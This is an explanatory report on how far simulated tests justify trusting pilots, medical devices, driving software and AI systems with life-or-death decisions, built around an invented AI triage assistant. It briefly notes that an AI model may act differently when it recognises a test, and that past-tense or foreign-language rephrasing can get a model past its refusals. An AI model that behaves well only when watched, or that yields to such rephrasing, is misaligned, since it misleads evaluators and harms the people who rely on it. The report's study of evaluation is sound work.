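# Trusting a person or an AI system with life-or-death decisions on the strength of a simulated test

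## The question, and the steps from a test result to trust

A simulated test imitates a situation so that a wrong decision harms no one. Airlines test pilots in flight simulators, medical schools test students with actors who play patients, engineers test self-driving software in virtual traffic, and AI companies test language models (the systems behind chatbots) in invented conversations before releasing them. The results help determine whether the test-taker, the person or AI system being tested, may go on to make decisions that can kill people.

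Examiners use simulations because they usually can't observe the real decision. Some situations are too rare to wait for. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put fatal car accidents in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles, so an examiner who rode with one driver for a year would learn almost nothing about that driver's fatal mistakes. Other situations are too dangerous or unethical to stage, such as an engine fire to test a pilot's response. Cook and Hatala (2016) explain in *Validation of educational assessments* that simulation lets medical examiners choose conditions that clinicians seldom see and procedures that could hurt a patient, and give every candidate the same case. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, make a similar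 argument for automated driving, where engineers can repeat a simulated crash as often as they like without injuring anyone.

The drawback of a simulated test is that it measures how well a candidate performs in a simulator, which, as Cook and Hatala point out, is rarely what anyone wants to know. People want to know how the candidate will perform on the hospital ward, and they use the simulated result as a stand-in.

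### Three hundred casualties

In an invented example, an ambulance service is considering an AI assistant for triage, the sorting of casualties by how urgently they need treatment. At an accident with more casualties than crews, a medic would describe each person to the assistant, which would assign one of four categories: treat now, can wait, minor injuries, or beyond help. A fatal error is a wrong category that would lead to a casualty's death, such as "can wait" for someone who is bleeding internally. Examiners test the assistant on 300 simulated casualties and find no fatal errors. The service must now decide what it can conclude about the assistant from this result, and it would face much the same question about a newly trained medic with the same record.

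Strictly, very little. On these 300 cases, in this simulator, under this marking scheme, the assistant made no fatal error. The service would like to conclude something far larger, that the assistant will seldom make one at real accidents and may therefore sort real people. Getting from the small claim to the large one takes a chain of further claims:

1. The simulator reproduces the features of a real accident that matter for the sorting decision. (Engineers call this fidelity.)
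2. The 300 cases resemble the casualties that the assistant will meet, both in kind and in proportion.
3. Three hundred cases are enough, given the fatal-error rate (the share of decisions with a fatal error) that the service will accept.
4. The assistant behaves at a real accident as it behaved in the test.
5. The examiners marked the answers soundly.
6. Where anyone has compared the two, good results in the simulation went with good decisions afterwards on real casualties.
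7. The permission that the service grants goes no further than the evidence does.

Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024) link such steps in *The interpretation-use argument*, an article on assessing students in the health professions. The conclusion of each step becomes the starting fact of the next, so if one claim is false, the error carries through to every later step.

One faulty step can break the chain. Suppose that all 300 casualties were adults. A breathing rate that is normal in an adult can be a bad sign in an infant, and the assistant may never have learned the difference. Even with an excellent simulator and flawless marking, the service would be wrong to send the assistant to a crash involving a nursery bus. Testing it on 3,000 more adults would not help. Or suppose that the examiners counted a fatal error only when the assistant ranked somebody too low. An assistant that answers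 "treat now" for every casualty would then get a perfect score, but it would not help crews at a real accident decide whom to reach first.

Other steps can also fail without anyone noticing. The simulator may supply an exact pulse for each casualty, while a medic at the roadside has to count it in the dark and sometimes gets it wrong. An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is probably in a test, and a person may take more care with an examiner in the room. The service may have tested the assistant with a medic reading every answer, then let it work alone.

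Small doubts also add up. If the service is 90 percent sure of each of the first five claims, and the doubts are independent, it should be only about 59 percent sure that all five hold. The sixth claim is a check on the other five together. If earlier assistants passed this test and then sorted real casualties well, the service has some reason to rely on the test even without knowing exactly why the simulator works. For a new kind of system and a rare kind of disaster, there will often be little or no such record.

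### Valid for what?

The chain is supposed to deliver what specialists in examinations call validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from a test result, for a stated use. A test on its own is therefore neither valid nor invalid, even if people call it "validated". Michael Kane built a method on this idea in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990). The evaluator first writes out the argument that leads from the score to the conclusion or decision, with every assumption it needs, and then looks for evidence on those assumptions, starting with the doubtful ones.

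In Kane's example, a college gives new students an algebra test, sends those above a cut-off to calculus and puts the rest in a remedial course. The obvious assumptions are that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra, and that the cut-off is in the right place. Kane adds that the remedial course must teach the missing algebra, that the students who passed must have had little to gain from taking it, and that running two courses must be better than redesigning one so that everybody can follow it. A college would probably never write these assumptions down, and none of them is about the test, but the placement system depends on them. Kane expects flaws in such arguments to lie mostly in the assumptions, because errors of logic are easier to spot and fix, and he finds unstated assumptions especially troublesome.

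In the triage case, the service assumes that the assistant sorts casualties better than whoever would otherwise do it, and that crews will act on the categories they receive. Three hundred clean cases provide no evidence for either assumption.

Cook and Hatala describe the four steps usually used to present Kane's method in medical education. Scoring turns a performance into a mark. Generalisation treats the marks as representative of how the candidate would do across all possible test cases. Extrapolation infers real-life performance from test performance, and implications uses that inference to reach a decision. Raymond and colleagues stress that Kane offered these steps as examples, not as a checklist. The seven claims about the triage assistant divide the same reasoning into smaller steps, mainly because treating extrapolation as one step obscures several separate doubts when lives depend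 on it.

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a practical guide to Kane's method, recommends collecting evidence on the most questionable assumption in the chain. Kane warned that without guidance people pick whatever evidence is convenient. For example, results from another ten thousand simulated adults are easy to collect but nearly useless if the doubt is about infants.

The same test can be good enough for one use and not for another. Cook and Hatala give as an example the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, a protein that doctors use as a marker of prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening healthy men, because it often raises false alarms and leads to needless biopsies, but the same test remains useful for following men after treatment. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool*, a study of surgical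 trainees, applies Kane's four steps to a checklist for setting up and docking a surgical robot. Although the assessors used a working robot and agreed well enough in their marks, the study concludes that the evidence supports using the checklist to give trainees feedback but does not yet justify using it to accredit them.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. The objection is reasonable, since the ambulance service could accept that the assistant's fatal-error rate is low and still refuse to use it, for example because it thinks a human being should answer for each decision. No further testing would settle that. Whether one word covers both questions matters less than whether someone answers them, and a pass in a simulator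 is mainly evidence about what the score means.

Philosophers of science have reached a similar position about models, which include simulators. Wendy Parker, in *Model Evaluation* (2024), describes several standards for judging a model, including how accurately and completely it represents its target and whether it is fit for its purpose. Parker notes that the choice of standard affects whether evaluators must look beyond the match between model and target. The adequacy-for-purpose view, which Parker has championed, requires them to. On this view, a model is adequate if a given kind of user, working in a given way and in given circumstances, is very likely to achieve the purpose with it, so one lucky success is not enough. A crude model may be adequate, while a detailed one may fail because its users cannot work with it. For example, a triage simulator with cartoon graphics could be adequate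 for testing whether the assistant applies the sorting rules, while a photorealistic one could be inadequate for testing how the assistant handles a medic's garbled description.

Some fields already follow this in practice. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract, describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. In automated driving, Braun and colleagues define a simulation model's validity domain as the set of operating conditions under which it is "sufficiently valid", and hold that no model can be absolutely valid.

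However, Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, using a case from microbiome research, that adequacy for purpose can fail as a tool of evaluation when the people who produce the data are not the people who use it. Simulated tests can have the same problem. One company may build the simulator, another organisation may run the 300 cases, and an ambulance service that has had no contact with either may rely on the result. The natural remedy is for the examiners to state which uses they had in mind, and for the service to treat any other use as untested.

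### Three conditions for a clean result

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks what safety tests of AI models can establish. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) Kaur names three conditions for any inference from a system's test performance to its behavior in deployment, where it does real tasks with real consequences.

A sample is statistically sufficient if it is large enough to tell a real difference from chance. The triage record of 300 clean cases just exceeds the 299 that Kaur requires to keep the risk of a false pass below 5 percent when the true rate of harm is 1 percent. A separate question is whether it is enough to rule out a rate of one fatal error per hundred casualties.

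Distributional validity means that the test cases represent the cases in deployment. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking the two, a clean test result sets no upper limit on harm in deployment. Let Q be the mix of cases in the test and P the mix in deployment, and suppose that every error falls within one region A of the possible cases. If A is almost absent from Q but makes up nearly all of P, the test-taker can pass the whole test and then fail almost every real case. The nursery bus is an example, with infants as region A.

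The gap between a test and real use can be measured, at least in part. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is limited evidence of a gap, because the real queries came from ordinary use, while the collections are meant to imitate attackers. Nobody can say how closely the collections resemble real attacks without a large public record of such attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

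The remaining condition, structural generalization, is that a pass reflects a lasting property of the test-taker and not a knack for passing. A language model may refuse a harmful request in one wording but comply when the user rephrases it in the past tense or another language. In the triage case, the examiners might have mentioned grey skin in their scenarios whenever the right answer was "treat now". An assistant that had learned to rely on that cue would do well until it met casualties from outside their scenarios. Medical students who memorise a marking checklist have the same weakness.

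These conditions cover much of the way from a test result to trust, but they largely leave it to others to decide how to score the test and what to allow on the strength of the result. Kaur takes the scoring rule as given, while noting that a stricter judge counts more harms and so changes the rate that the test measures. Kaur also matches test designs to the claims they support, so a developer can see what it may claim. But what an ambulance service should then allow also depends on who is standing by to correct a mistake.

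### Competent, reliable, trusted

People may mean quite different things when they say that a test-taker has "proved itself". Competence is what the test-taker is able to do. Raymond and colleagues treat it as a set of latent traits in a person that no one can measure directly. Assessors infer it from performance, which also depends on the person's circumstances and workplace.

Reliability is how consistently the test-taker gets decisions right under working conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby mention engineering measures of it such as failures per hour, the probability of failure on demand and the probability of a fatality per mile. A medic who knows triage thoroughly is competent but may be unreliable in the fourteenth hour of a shift. The assistant that answers "treat now" for everyone is perfectly reliable at never ranking a casualty too low, but it has no competence at triage.

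Trust comes from other people. Braun and colleagues adopt a definition of credibility as "the quality to elicit belief or trust" in simulation results, and infer that nobody can produce it objectively, although sound reasoning about validity can support it. People can therefore trust an assistant too little or too much. Crews may ignore one that is nearly always right, or follow a poor one because they heard that it scored 300 out of 300. Either mistake changes how many people die, even though the assistant gives wrong answers just as often.

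Another option is to reduce how much trust the AI needs. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a long engineering tradition of requiring near-complete understanding of any critical component. They consider that infeasible for machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from examples, so they would surround the AI with simpler systems that guard against its mistakes. They admit that a guard on a self-driving car has to perceive the other vehicles, which generally requires machine learning too. In triage, the medic could be the guard if she looks at the casualty again. If she only compares the assistant's answer with the description she gave it, neither of them will catch a mistake in that description.

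## How regulators decide that a simulator is close enough to reality

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and vehicles have official procedures for checking whether a simulator resembles reality, but the ambulance service with its 300 simulated casualties has none. A developer or operator submits the simulator, or results from it, along with a comparison against real measurements, and the regulator decides which real-world training or testing the simulation may replace. Aviation regulators publish most of the permitted differences between simulator and aircraft in knots and degrees. Nobody publishes such limits for simulations of patients or road traffic, so the developer has to argue that its simulation is good enough.

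### Full-flight simulators

A full-flight simulator is a copy of an airliner's cockpit on a moving platform, with a computer that calculates how the aircraft would respond to the pilot's actions. The US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grades these simulators from Level A up to Level D. Pilots may do more of their training and testing in a simulator with a higher grade.

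To get a level, the operator submits a file of test results, and most of the tests work the same way. Engineers take a recording of a real aircraft performing a manoeuvre, such as a take-off. They set the simulator to the same weight, balance and weather, feed in the same movements of the controls, and plot the simulator's response over the aircraft's. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016) set out how far apart the two curves may lie. A few of the entries are below. (Pitch is how far the nose points up or down, and angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.)

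| Test | Largest permitted difference from the aircraft data | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Normal take-off | 3 knots of airspeed, 1.5° of pitch, 1.5° of angle of attack, 20 feet of height | A to D |
| Take-off with a critical engine failure | The same, plus 2° of roll, 2° of sideslip and 3° of heading | A to D |
| Normal landing | 3 knots, 1.5° of pitch, 1.5° of angle of attack, 10 feet or 10% of height | B to D |
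| Stopping on an icy runway | 200 feet or 10% of the distance | C and D |
| Full stall, past the stall angle | No number, only the correct trend through to recovery | C and D |

Engineers must show the normal take-off at two weights, one near the maximum and one light, because a model that is accurate for a full aircraft can be wrong for an empty one. In another group of tests, they change the engine power, the flaps or the landing gear and then leave the controls alone for 15 seconds. This can expose small errors in the model that a pilot would otherwise correct without noticing.

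Airlines most need simulators for dangerous situations, but the more dangerous the manoeuvre, the less real-world data there is. For a sudden engine failure after take-off, a manufacturer may record the data at a safe altitude, even though an aircraft behaves a little differently close to the runway. If neither flight tests nor the manufacturer's performance manual cover icy runways, engineers may start from stopping distances on a dry runway and calculate the effect of the ice.

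Under the FAA's flight simulator regulations, *14 CFR Part 60* (2016), evaluators judge a simulator subjectively as well as by its curves, and they evaluate it again later. Operators must log its discrepancies, and a simulator can lose its qualification automatically.

Before 1980, American airline pilots could use a simulator to supplement their training in the aircraft but not fully replace it. That year, according to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), an appendix to the training rules let airlines use simulators for up to 100 percent of the required training, testing and checking, depending on the simulator's level. An experienced airline pilot can now qualify on a new type of aircraft entirely in a top-level simulator, and her first flight in the real aircraft may carry passengers, with a training captain supervising.

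The table of tolerances supports only part of that permission. Agreement to within 3 knots is good evidence that the simulator moves like the aircraft. But comparing their curves cannot show whether a pilot who copes in the simulator will also cope in the air, because the curves don't measure the pilot. For that, the FAA can rely on other facts: the pilot already holds a licence, has usually flown other airliners, and shares the cockpit with a colleague.

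### Past the stall warning

For many years the FAA accepted simulators, even at Level D, that had no valid model of a full stall. A wing stalls when its angle of attack becomes so large that the air stops following its upper surface. Lift drops, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover, even close to the ground. Airline pilots used to practise only up to the first warning, which often comes from a "stick shaker" that rattles the control column. A simulator could therefore meet the FAA's standard without being accurate much beyond that point.

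In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues describe how the FAA's own Level D simulator of a Boeing 737-800 behaved in a stall. Its original model acted like a perfectly symmetrical aircraft, so in a wings-level stall nearly all the movement was in pitch, whereas a real aircraft can roll to one side. This difference became a problem when the United States required airline pilots to train to recover from full stalls by early 2019, nearly always in simulators.

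Full-stall data may be hard to obtain for every type of airliner. A committee of experts proposed instead to build models from aerodynamic calculations, wind-tunnel measurements and the advice of a pilot who had stalled the aircraft. Schroeder and colleagues noted that no data existed to confirm that this would work, so they ran an experiment.

The researchers divided 45 airline pilots, all qualified on some version of the 737, into three groups of 15 and trained each group on a different stall model. The first was the original. The second, the "representative" model, followed the committee's method and used no flight-test data for the full stall. Boeing built the third, the "specific" model, from recordings of hundreds of full stalls in the 737-800, and the researchers treated it as an accurate model of the aircraft. Each pilot practised two stalls, one in a turn at 2,500 feet and one straight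 ahead at 39,000 feet, until the instructor had twice rated the recovery as adequate. The pilot then did each stall once more as a check, always on the specific model. If training on a crude model created bad habits, pilots trained that way should have done worse in the check.

The average pilot in each group reached the standard that the researchers called desired performance, and the groups did not differ significantly in instructors' ratings or in the number of secondary stalls. They did differ in recovery time at low altitude, where the averages of the representative and specific groups were 2.8 seconds apart. At high altitude, the pilots who had trained on the original model could tell that the check felt different.

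Nine test pilots also compared the models, without knowing which one they were flying. They disagreed widely, though all but one had stalled a 737 or its naval version. When asked whether a given model could be useful for training in a given stall, one pilot might answer 1 on a seven-point scale and another 6. One said that the real aircraft never rolls more than 10 to 15 degrees in a stall, while another remembered rolls of up to 90 degrees at high altitude. Some agreed that the original model had rolled enough to need significant correction in the low-altitude stall, although it had no roll-off. This disagreement is awkward for regulators, who rely on expert opinion when they don't have enough measurements.

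The model mattered more when the researchers surprised the airline pilots with a stall before training. Pilots flying the original model rolled least. They lost about 600 feet on average with either the original or the representative model, and more with the specific model. An examiner who tested pilots on the original model could therefore have overestimated how well they would recover in the aircraft.

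The study is fairly reassuring about training an average pilot for a stall he knows is coming. But each group had only 15 pilots, and Schroeder and colleagues had not worked out how large a difference their experiment could reliably detect, so "no difference found" doesn't mean that the models are equally good. The truth model was also a simulation, and none of the pilots went on to stall a real 737, so the experiment measured how well training carries over from one simulator model to another. A simulator on the ground also cannot reproduce sustained changes in g-force. One pilot recovering at high altitude pulled and pushed so abruptly that the calculated load on the aircraft swung by more than 1 g, which he would certainly have felt in a real one. The researchers warn that a simulator can hide this kind of overcontrol.

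In its 2016 standards, the FAA accepted weaker evidence for full stalls but limited what that evidence can be used for. The simulator must give the stall warning and reach the stall within 3 knots of the speeds at which the real aircraft does. Past the stall angle, it only has to show the correct trend. Where flight tests would be unsafe, manufacturers may use data from an engineering simulator for angles of attack beyond the point where the aircraft's stall protection activates, so evaluators are then comparing one simulator with another. A Level D simulator qualifies for full-stall training only if its certificate lists that task, and pilots may practise recovering from other extreme attitudes only inside the simulator's "validation envelope".

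### Virtual patients in place of animals

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to take it as a medicine. An overdose can leave a sleeping patient unconscious or dead by morning. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin estimates the patient's blood sugar every few minutes, and an algorithm sets how much insulin a pump delivers. Developers would ordinarily test such an algorithm on animals before people tried it. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, agreed that they could replace the animal tests with a computer simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova.

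The UVA/Padova simulator is a set of equations that describe how glucose and insulin move through the body. Glucose enters the blood from the gut after a meal, and the liver releases more. The pump delivers insulin under the skin, and the insulin seeps into the blood. The tissues take up glucose at a rate that depends on how much insulin is present. Other models represent the pump and the sensor, including the sensor's errors. The version that the FDA accepted had 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), each with different values for parameters such as body weight and sensitivity to insulin. In a simulated trial, the algorithm receives the sensor's readings and sets the insulin doses, and the simulator calculates the resulting blood sugar.

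An engineer can check a 737 simulator against a real 737, but the virtual patients had no real counterparts to be checked against. The developers had fitted the underlying model of how the body handles a meal largely to measurements from healthy volunteers, then altered it to represent people who make no insulin. To support the model, they showed that the virtual patients differed from one another in important traits about as much as real patients do. This is much weaker evidence than matching a recorded take-off to within 3 knots, because a population can have the right spread of traits while the equations mispredict an individual's blood sugar on a bad night.

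However, the simulator only had to be better than the animal tests it replaced. Developers learn little about a ten-year-old who has too much insulin in her blood and hasn't eaten dinner by testing a few diabetic dogs or pigs. With the simulator, they can create the same situation in a hundred virtual children, repeat the test with a faulty sensor, and change the algorithm the next morning.

The FDA still required trials on people, and the simulator's developers described simulation as a prerequisite for those trials, not a substitute. If an algorithm drives many virtual patients into dangerously low blood sugar, its designers have good reason to fix it before anyone wears it. Good simulated results are a reason to start a careful trial with medical staff close by. The early simulator left out things that matter at night. It had no glucagon, a hormone the body uses to raise blood sugar, and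 each virtual patient's sensitivity to insulin stayed the same all day and night. The developers later added glucagon and daily changes in insulin sensitivity. Even so, a human trial may reveal something nobody thought to put into the equations, such as a patient forgetting to put the pump back on after a swim.

### How much evidence is enough?

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard that gives medical-device makers a general way to judge whether a computer model is close enough to reality. V&V stands for verification, which means checking that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which means checking that the equations match reality. The FDA used the standard's approach in its November 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer models.

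A developer first writes down the question it needs to answer and the model's "context of use", meaning its exact role in answering that question. The developer then rates the model's risk, which combines model influence (how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how much harm a wrong decision could cause). The higher this risk, the stronger the evidence the developer has to provide, such as closer agreement with measurements, a larger number of measurements, or validation under conditions nearer to the intended use.

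For example, a company might use the diabetes simulator to choose between two settings for its device in a hospital trial, where nurses will check each patient's blood sugar and keep glucose within reach. The simulator has some influence on the decision, but the nurses would notice a mistake quickly. The same company might instead ask to sell the device for overnight use at home without any human trial. That decision would depend almost entirely on the simulator, and a mistake could kill people in their sleep. The company would need far better evidence for the second use, even though the simulator is the same.

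A company that can't show that its model predicts rare overnight lows in blood sugar can also run a larger human trial and rely less on the model. This is often more realistic, because the missing validation data would have to come from patients anyway.

V&V 40 has no formula for turning a risk rating into a required accuracy. The developer proposes the accuracy goals, and the FDA's reviewers judge whether they are strict enough. Since a low risk rating saves the developer money, much depends on how willing the reviewers are to disagree. The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models based on known mechanisms, such as blood flow or glucose uptake, but not models built purely from data, such as machine-learning models. A developer whose virtual patients were generated by a neural network would have to justify them some other way.

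A Level D flight simulator rates about as high as possible on this scale, because a pilot's qualification can depend entirely on it and an error could crash an airliner. The FAA can set hundreds of pages of tests and tolerances for the simulator because there are real aircraft to measure.

### Virtual traffic

An automated driving system uses sensors and software to drive a vehicle without a human driver. To sell fully automated vehicles in the European Union, a manufacturer needs type-approval, an official finding that the design meets the rules. The European Commission set the technical requirements in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which it adopted in August 2022 and which at first applied to vehicles made in small series.

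Under this regulation, a manufacturer may use simulated tests as part of its evidence if it also submits a credibility assessment, a documented review of whether the simulation is reliable enough for that purpose. The review must cover the simulation's capabilities and limits, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and input data are sound, and whether the people who run it are competent. It must also cover whether the simulation is suitable for assessing this particular driving system in the vehicle's intended operating conditions. To validate the simulation, the manufacturer runs some scenarios both in simulation and physically and compares the results.

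The regulation has no counterpart to the FAA's table, so the manufacturer chooses which quantities to compare, such as speed, braking or distance to a pedestrian, and justifies how closely the simulator must match reality on each. The approval authority audits this reasoning, and testers also drive the vehicle on a track and on the road. If the audit and the driving tests go well, the authority approves the vehicle. The simulator gets no general approval and counts as evidence only for that application.

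On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must run a safety management system for as long as the product exists. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* lists simulation, track tests and real-world tests among the credible methods manufacturers must use, and adds that monitoring continues after the vehicles are on the road.

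No manufacturer can get approval under this regulation yet. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless enough member countries object within six months of the UN's notice to them (United Nations, 2026), so approvals cannot start before early 2027. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

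Older UN guidelines already recommend that manufacturers compare virtual with physical tests and justify any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios they compared. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point to these guidelines and to a similar procedure at Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for consumers. Euro NCAP also combines a check of the simulation with physical tests, but its procedure allows the simulated car to have idealised perception. This means engineers can give the driving software a pedestrian's position instead of making it find her in a camera image. When they do, a pass is evidence about the car's braking and steering, but not about its ability to detect pedestrians.

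### What the comparisons have found

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways it can mislead a tester. If the simulator is easier than the road, a car can pass a test it would have failed in reality, which gives false confidence. If the simulator is harder than the road or has some other flaw, a car can fail a test it would have passed in reality, and engineers spend time on a defect that doesn't exist.

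Studies have found that some failures in simulation did not recur on the physical vehicle. Different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and these also differed from real-world results. Some simulators give different results when they run the same test twice. Tests in which the software only reacted to recorded images sometimes pointed to different failures than tests in which it steered the car.

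Nobody has a good figure for the average size of the gap. The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies, and 132 of them compared simulated with real results directly or in matched conditions. They measured very different things. Sensor data or perception was compared in 107, for instance how often software recognised an object in a synthetic image and in a real one. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped this work but did not try to pool the results. They also warn that unsuccessful methods and companies' internal tests may be missing from the literature.

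Much of the research tries to shrink the gap between simulation and reality, and 179 of the studies propose a way to do so. More realistic images don't necessarily make a simulation a better test, because they may not change anything the car does. But a tiny error in timing can reverse a result. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If the simulator leaves out a tenth of a second of delay in the brakes, a car that stops one metre short of a pedestrian in the simulation would hit the pedestrian on the road.

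Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to trace how a flaw in the simulator affects the car's behaviour and, through it, the test verdict. This would need pairs of tests, one simulated and one physical, covering all four combinations of pass and fail. Here is an example of 1,000 pairs, with invented numbers.

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | 940 | 10 |
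| **Fails in simulation** | 30 | 20 |

The simulation matches the track result in 960 of 1,000 cases, so its maker could truthfully advertise 96 percent agreement. But the car failed on the track 30 times, and the simulation missed ten of those failures. Of the 50 failures it reported, 30 were false alarms. For a decision about lives, missing a third of the real failures matters more than the overall agreement, which hides it. Adding another thousand easy scenarios that any car passes would raise the agreement figure without changing the share of failures missed.

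Running the same simulator more times doesn't show whether it is close enough to reality. More runs reduce the uncertainty from random variation, but an error in the simulator, such as tyres that grip too well, affects every run. Comparing the results with a second simulator is a better check, although the two may agree because they share the same faulty tyre model.

Braun and colleagues propose attaching a "contract" to every model in a driving simulation. The contract states an assumption, which is the set of conditions in which the model is valid, and a guarantee, which is the accuracy it delivers in those conditions. Each test case has its own contract, which states the conditions that will occur in the test and the accuracy the tester needs. The combined models are suitable if their assumption covers all the conditions of the test and their guarantee is at least as strict as the test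 requires. For example, a tyre model validated only on dry roads would not qualify for a test in the rain. Monitoring software can also detect when a running simulation leaves the conditions in which its models are valid, for instance because a skidding car goes faster than the model allows.

The idea resembles the FAA's validation envelope, but someone still has to measure where each model is valid. Those measurements can also go out of date, and companies update driving software far more often than Boeing changes the wings of a 737. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, retraining the driving software or replacing a sensor model can change which differences matter, so earlier comparisons may hold for some claims and not for others.

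### A known machine, and people who are not

Aviation has an advantage because a flight simulator only has to imitate the aircraft. The unpredictable human is the pilot, a real person taking the test. The manufacturer has measured the aircraft in flight, and one 737-800 flies much like the next. In diabetes and driving, the test-taker is an algorithm, and the simulator has to imitate unpredictable people. A diabetes simulator has to imitate a body that differs from every other body and changes during the day. A driving simulator has to imitate a motorist who may wave the car through, speed up out of spite or look at his phone.

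Recordings of real people only partly solve this. A developer can replay the traffic at a real junction, but the drivers in the recording reacted to whatever was there that day. If the automated car now brakes earlier, the recorded driver behind it will carry on as before and may drive straight through it. To make the other drivers react, developers need a model of how drivers behave. Making simulated traffic realistic was the second most common target in the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, after camera perception. Patient records have the same limitation, because they show a patient's blood sugar after the dose she took but not what another dose would have done.

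The contrast between machines and living things is not absolute, though. An aircraft also becomes hard to predict past the stall. Boeing added random variation to its model so that no two stalls would be alike, test pilots disagreed about what the aircraft does, and the FAA dropped its numerical tolerances. Engineers can also measure some processes in the living parts of a simulation well, such as how quickly insulin passes from under the skin into the blood. The most important questions seem to be whether anyone has measurements from the conditions that the test covers, and whether the thing measured will behave the same way next time.

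The triage assistant is a difficult case by this standard. Its examiners should compare their simulated casualties with ambulance records to check whether the pulses and breathing rates are plausible. But the records come from accidents where human medics chose whom to treat first, so they can't show whether a casualty who died would have lived if the crew had reached her ten minutes earlier.

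## Scripted scenarios, and what happens when the event comes as a surprise

A simulator that matches the aircraft to within a knot can still give a misleading result if the examiner runs the wrong cases in it. Most examiners use scripted scenarios, test cases whose course they write in advance. A pilot due for a check usually knows which emergencies to expect and roughly when each will come. Kolisch, a training specialist quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, complained that pilots practise the approach to a stall as a scripted manoeuvre in unrealistic conditions, which he called "choreography".

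In a real stall, the pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out that it is a stall and not a faulty instrument, and then carry out the recovery. In a scripted check, the examiner has told the pilot to expect a stall, so the pilot has little left to notice or work out before starting the recovery.

### Eighteen pilots and three familiar emergencies

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, measured how much surprise matters in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a 747 simulator and gave them three emergencies that airline pilots must practise regularly: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off.

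All 18 pilots responded correctly to each emergency when the researchers presented it as instructors do in training. The researchers then presented the same emergencies in less predictable circumstances, and the pilots "frequently struggled or made critical errors", according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Their responses, which had been nearly uniform, now differed widely.

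A script can help a pilot handle a simulated engine failure. Instructors usually cut the engine close to the speed above which the plane can no longer stop on the runway, so a pilot who knows this can have his foot ready on the rudder pedal. On an ordinary flight he has no reason to, and the engine may fail 20 seconds later in the takeoff, when he is talking to air traffic control.

An examiner who saw only the first half of the experiment would have had no reason to worry about any of these pilots. But the study doesn't show exactly what went wrong in the second half. Casner and his colleagues did not report checking how surprised the pilots were, so some of the errors may have come from emergencies that were harder to recognise, or harder to fly, than the training versions.

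### One stall, announced and unannounced

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without, to isolate surprise. They define surprise as a mismatch between what a person expects and what she perceives. It differs from startle, the reflex that follows a loud bang or a flash of light.

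All the pilots first had a briefing on stall recovery and practised in the simulator. For the announced stall, the researchers told them that they would stall after crossing a landmark. For the unannounced one, the researchers falsely said that the stall exercises were over and that the next part was about illusions of movement. As the pilot approached a landmark, they asked him to rate how sick he felt on a scale mounted low down beside the throttles. While he was looking at it, a strong artificial tailwind cut his airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Half the pilots had the unannounced stall first and half had it second.

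The researchers then checked four steps of the recovery procedure recommended by the FAA, using the simulator's recordings. (The autothrottle controls engine power automatically, and trim holds the nose at a chosen angle.)

| Step | Pilots out of 20, stall announced | Pilots out of 20, stall unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the autothrottle before moving the other controls | 11 | 6 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
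| Pushed down promptly and long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Used trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

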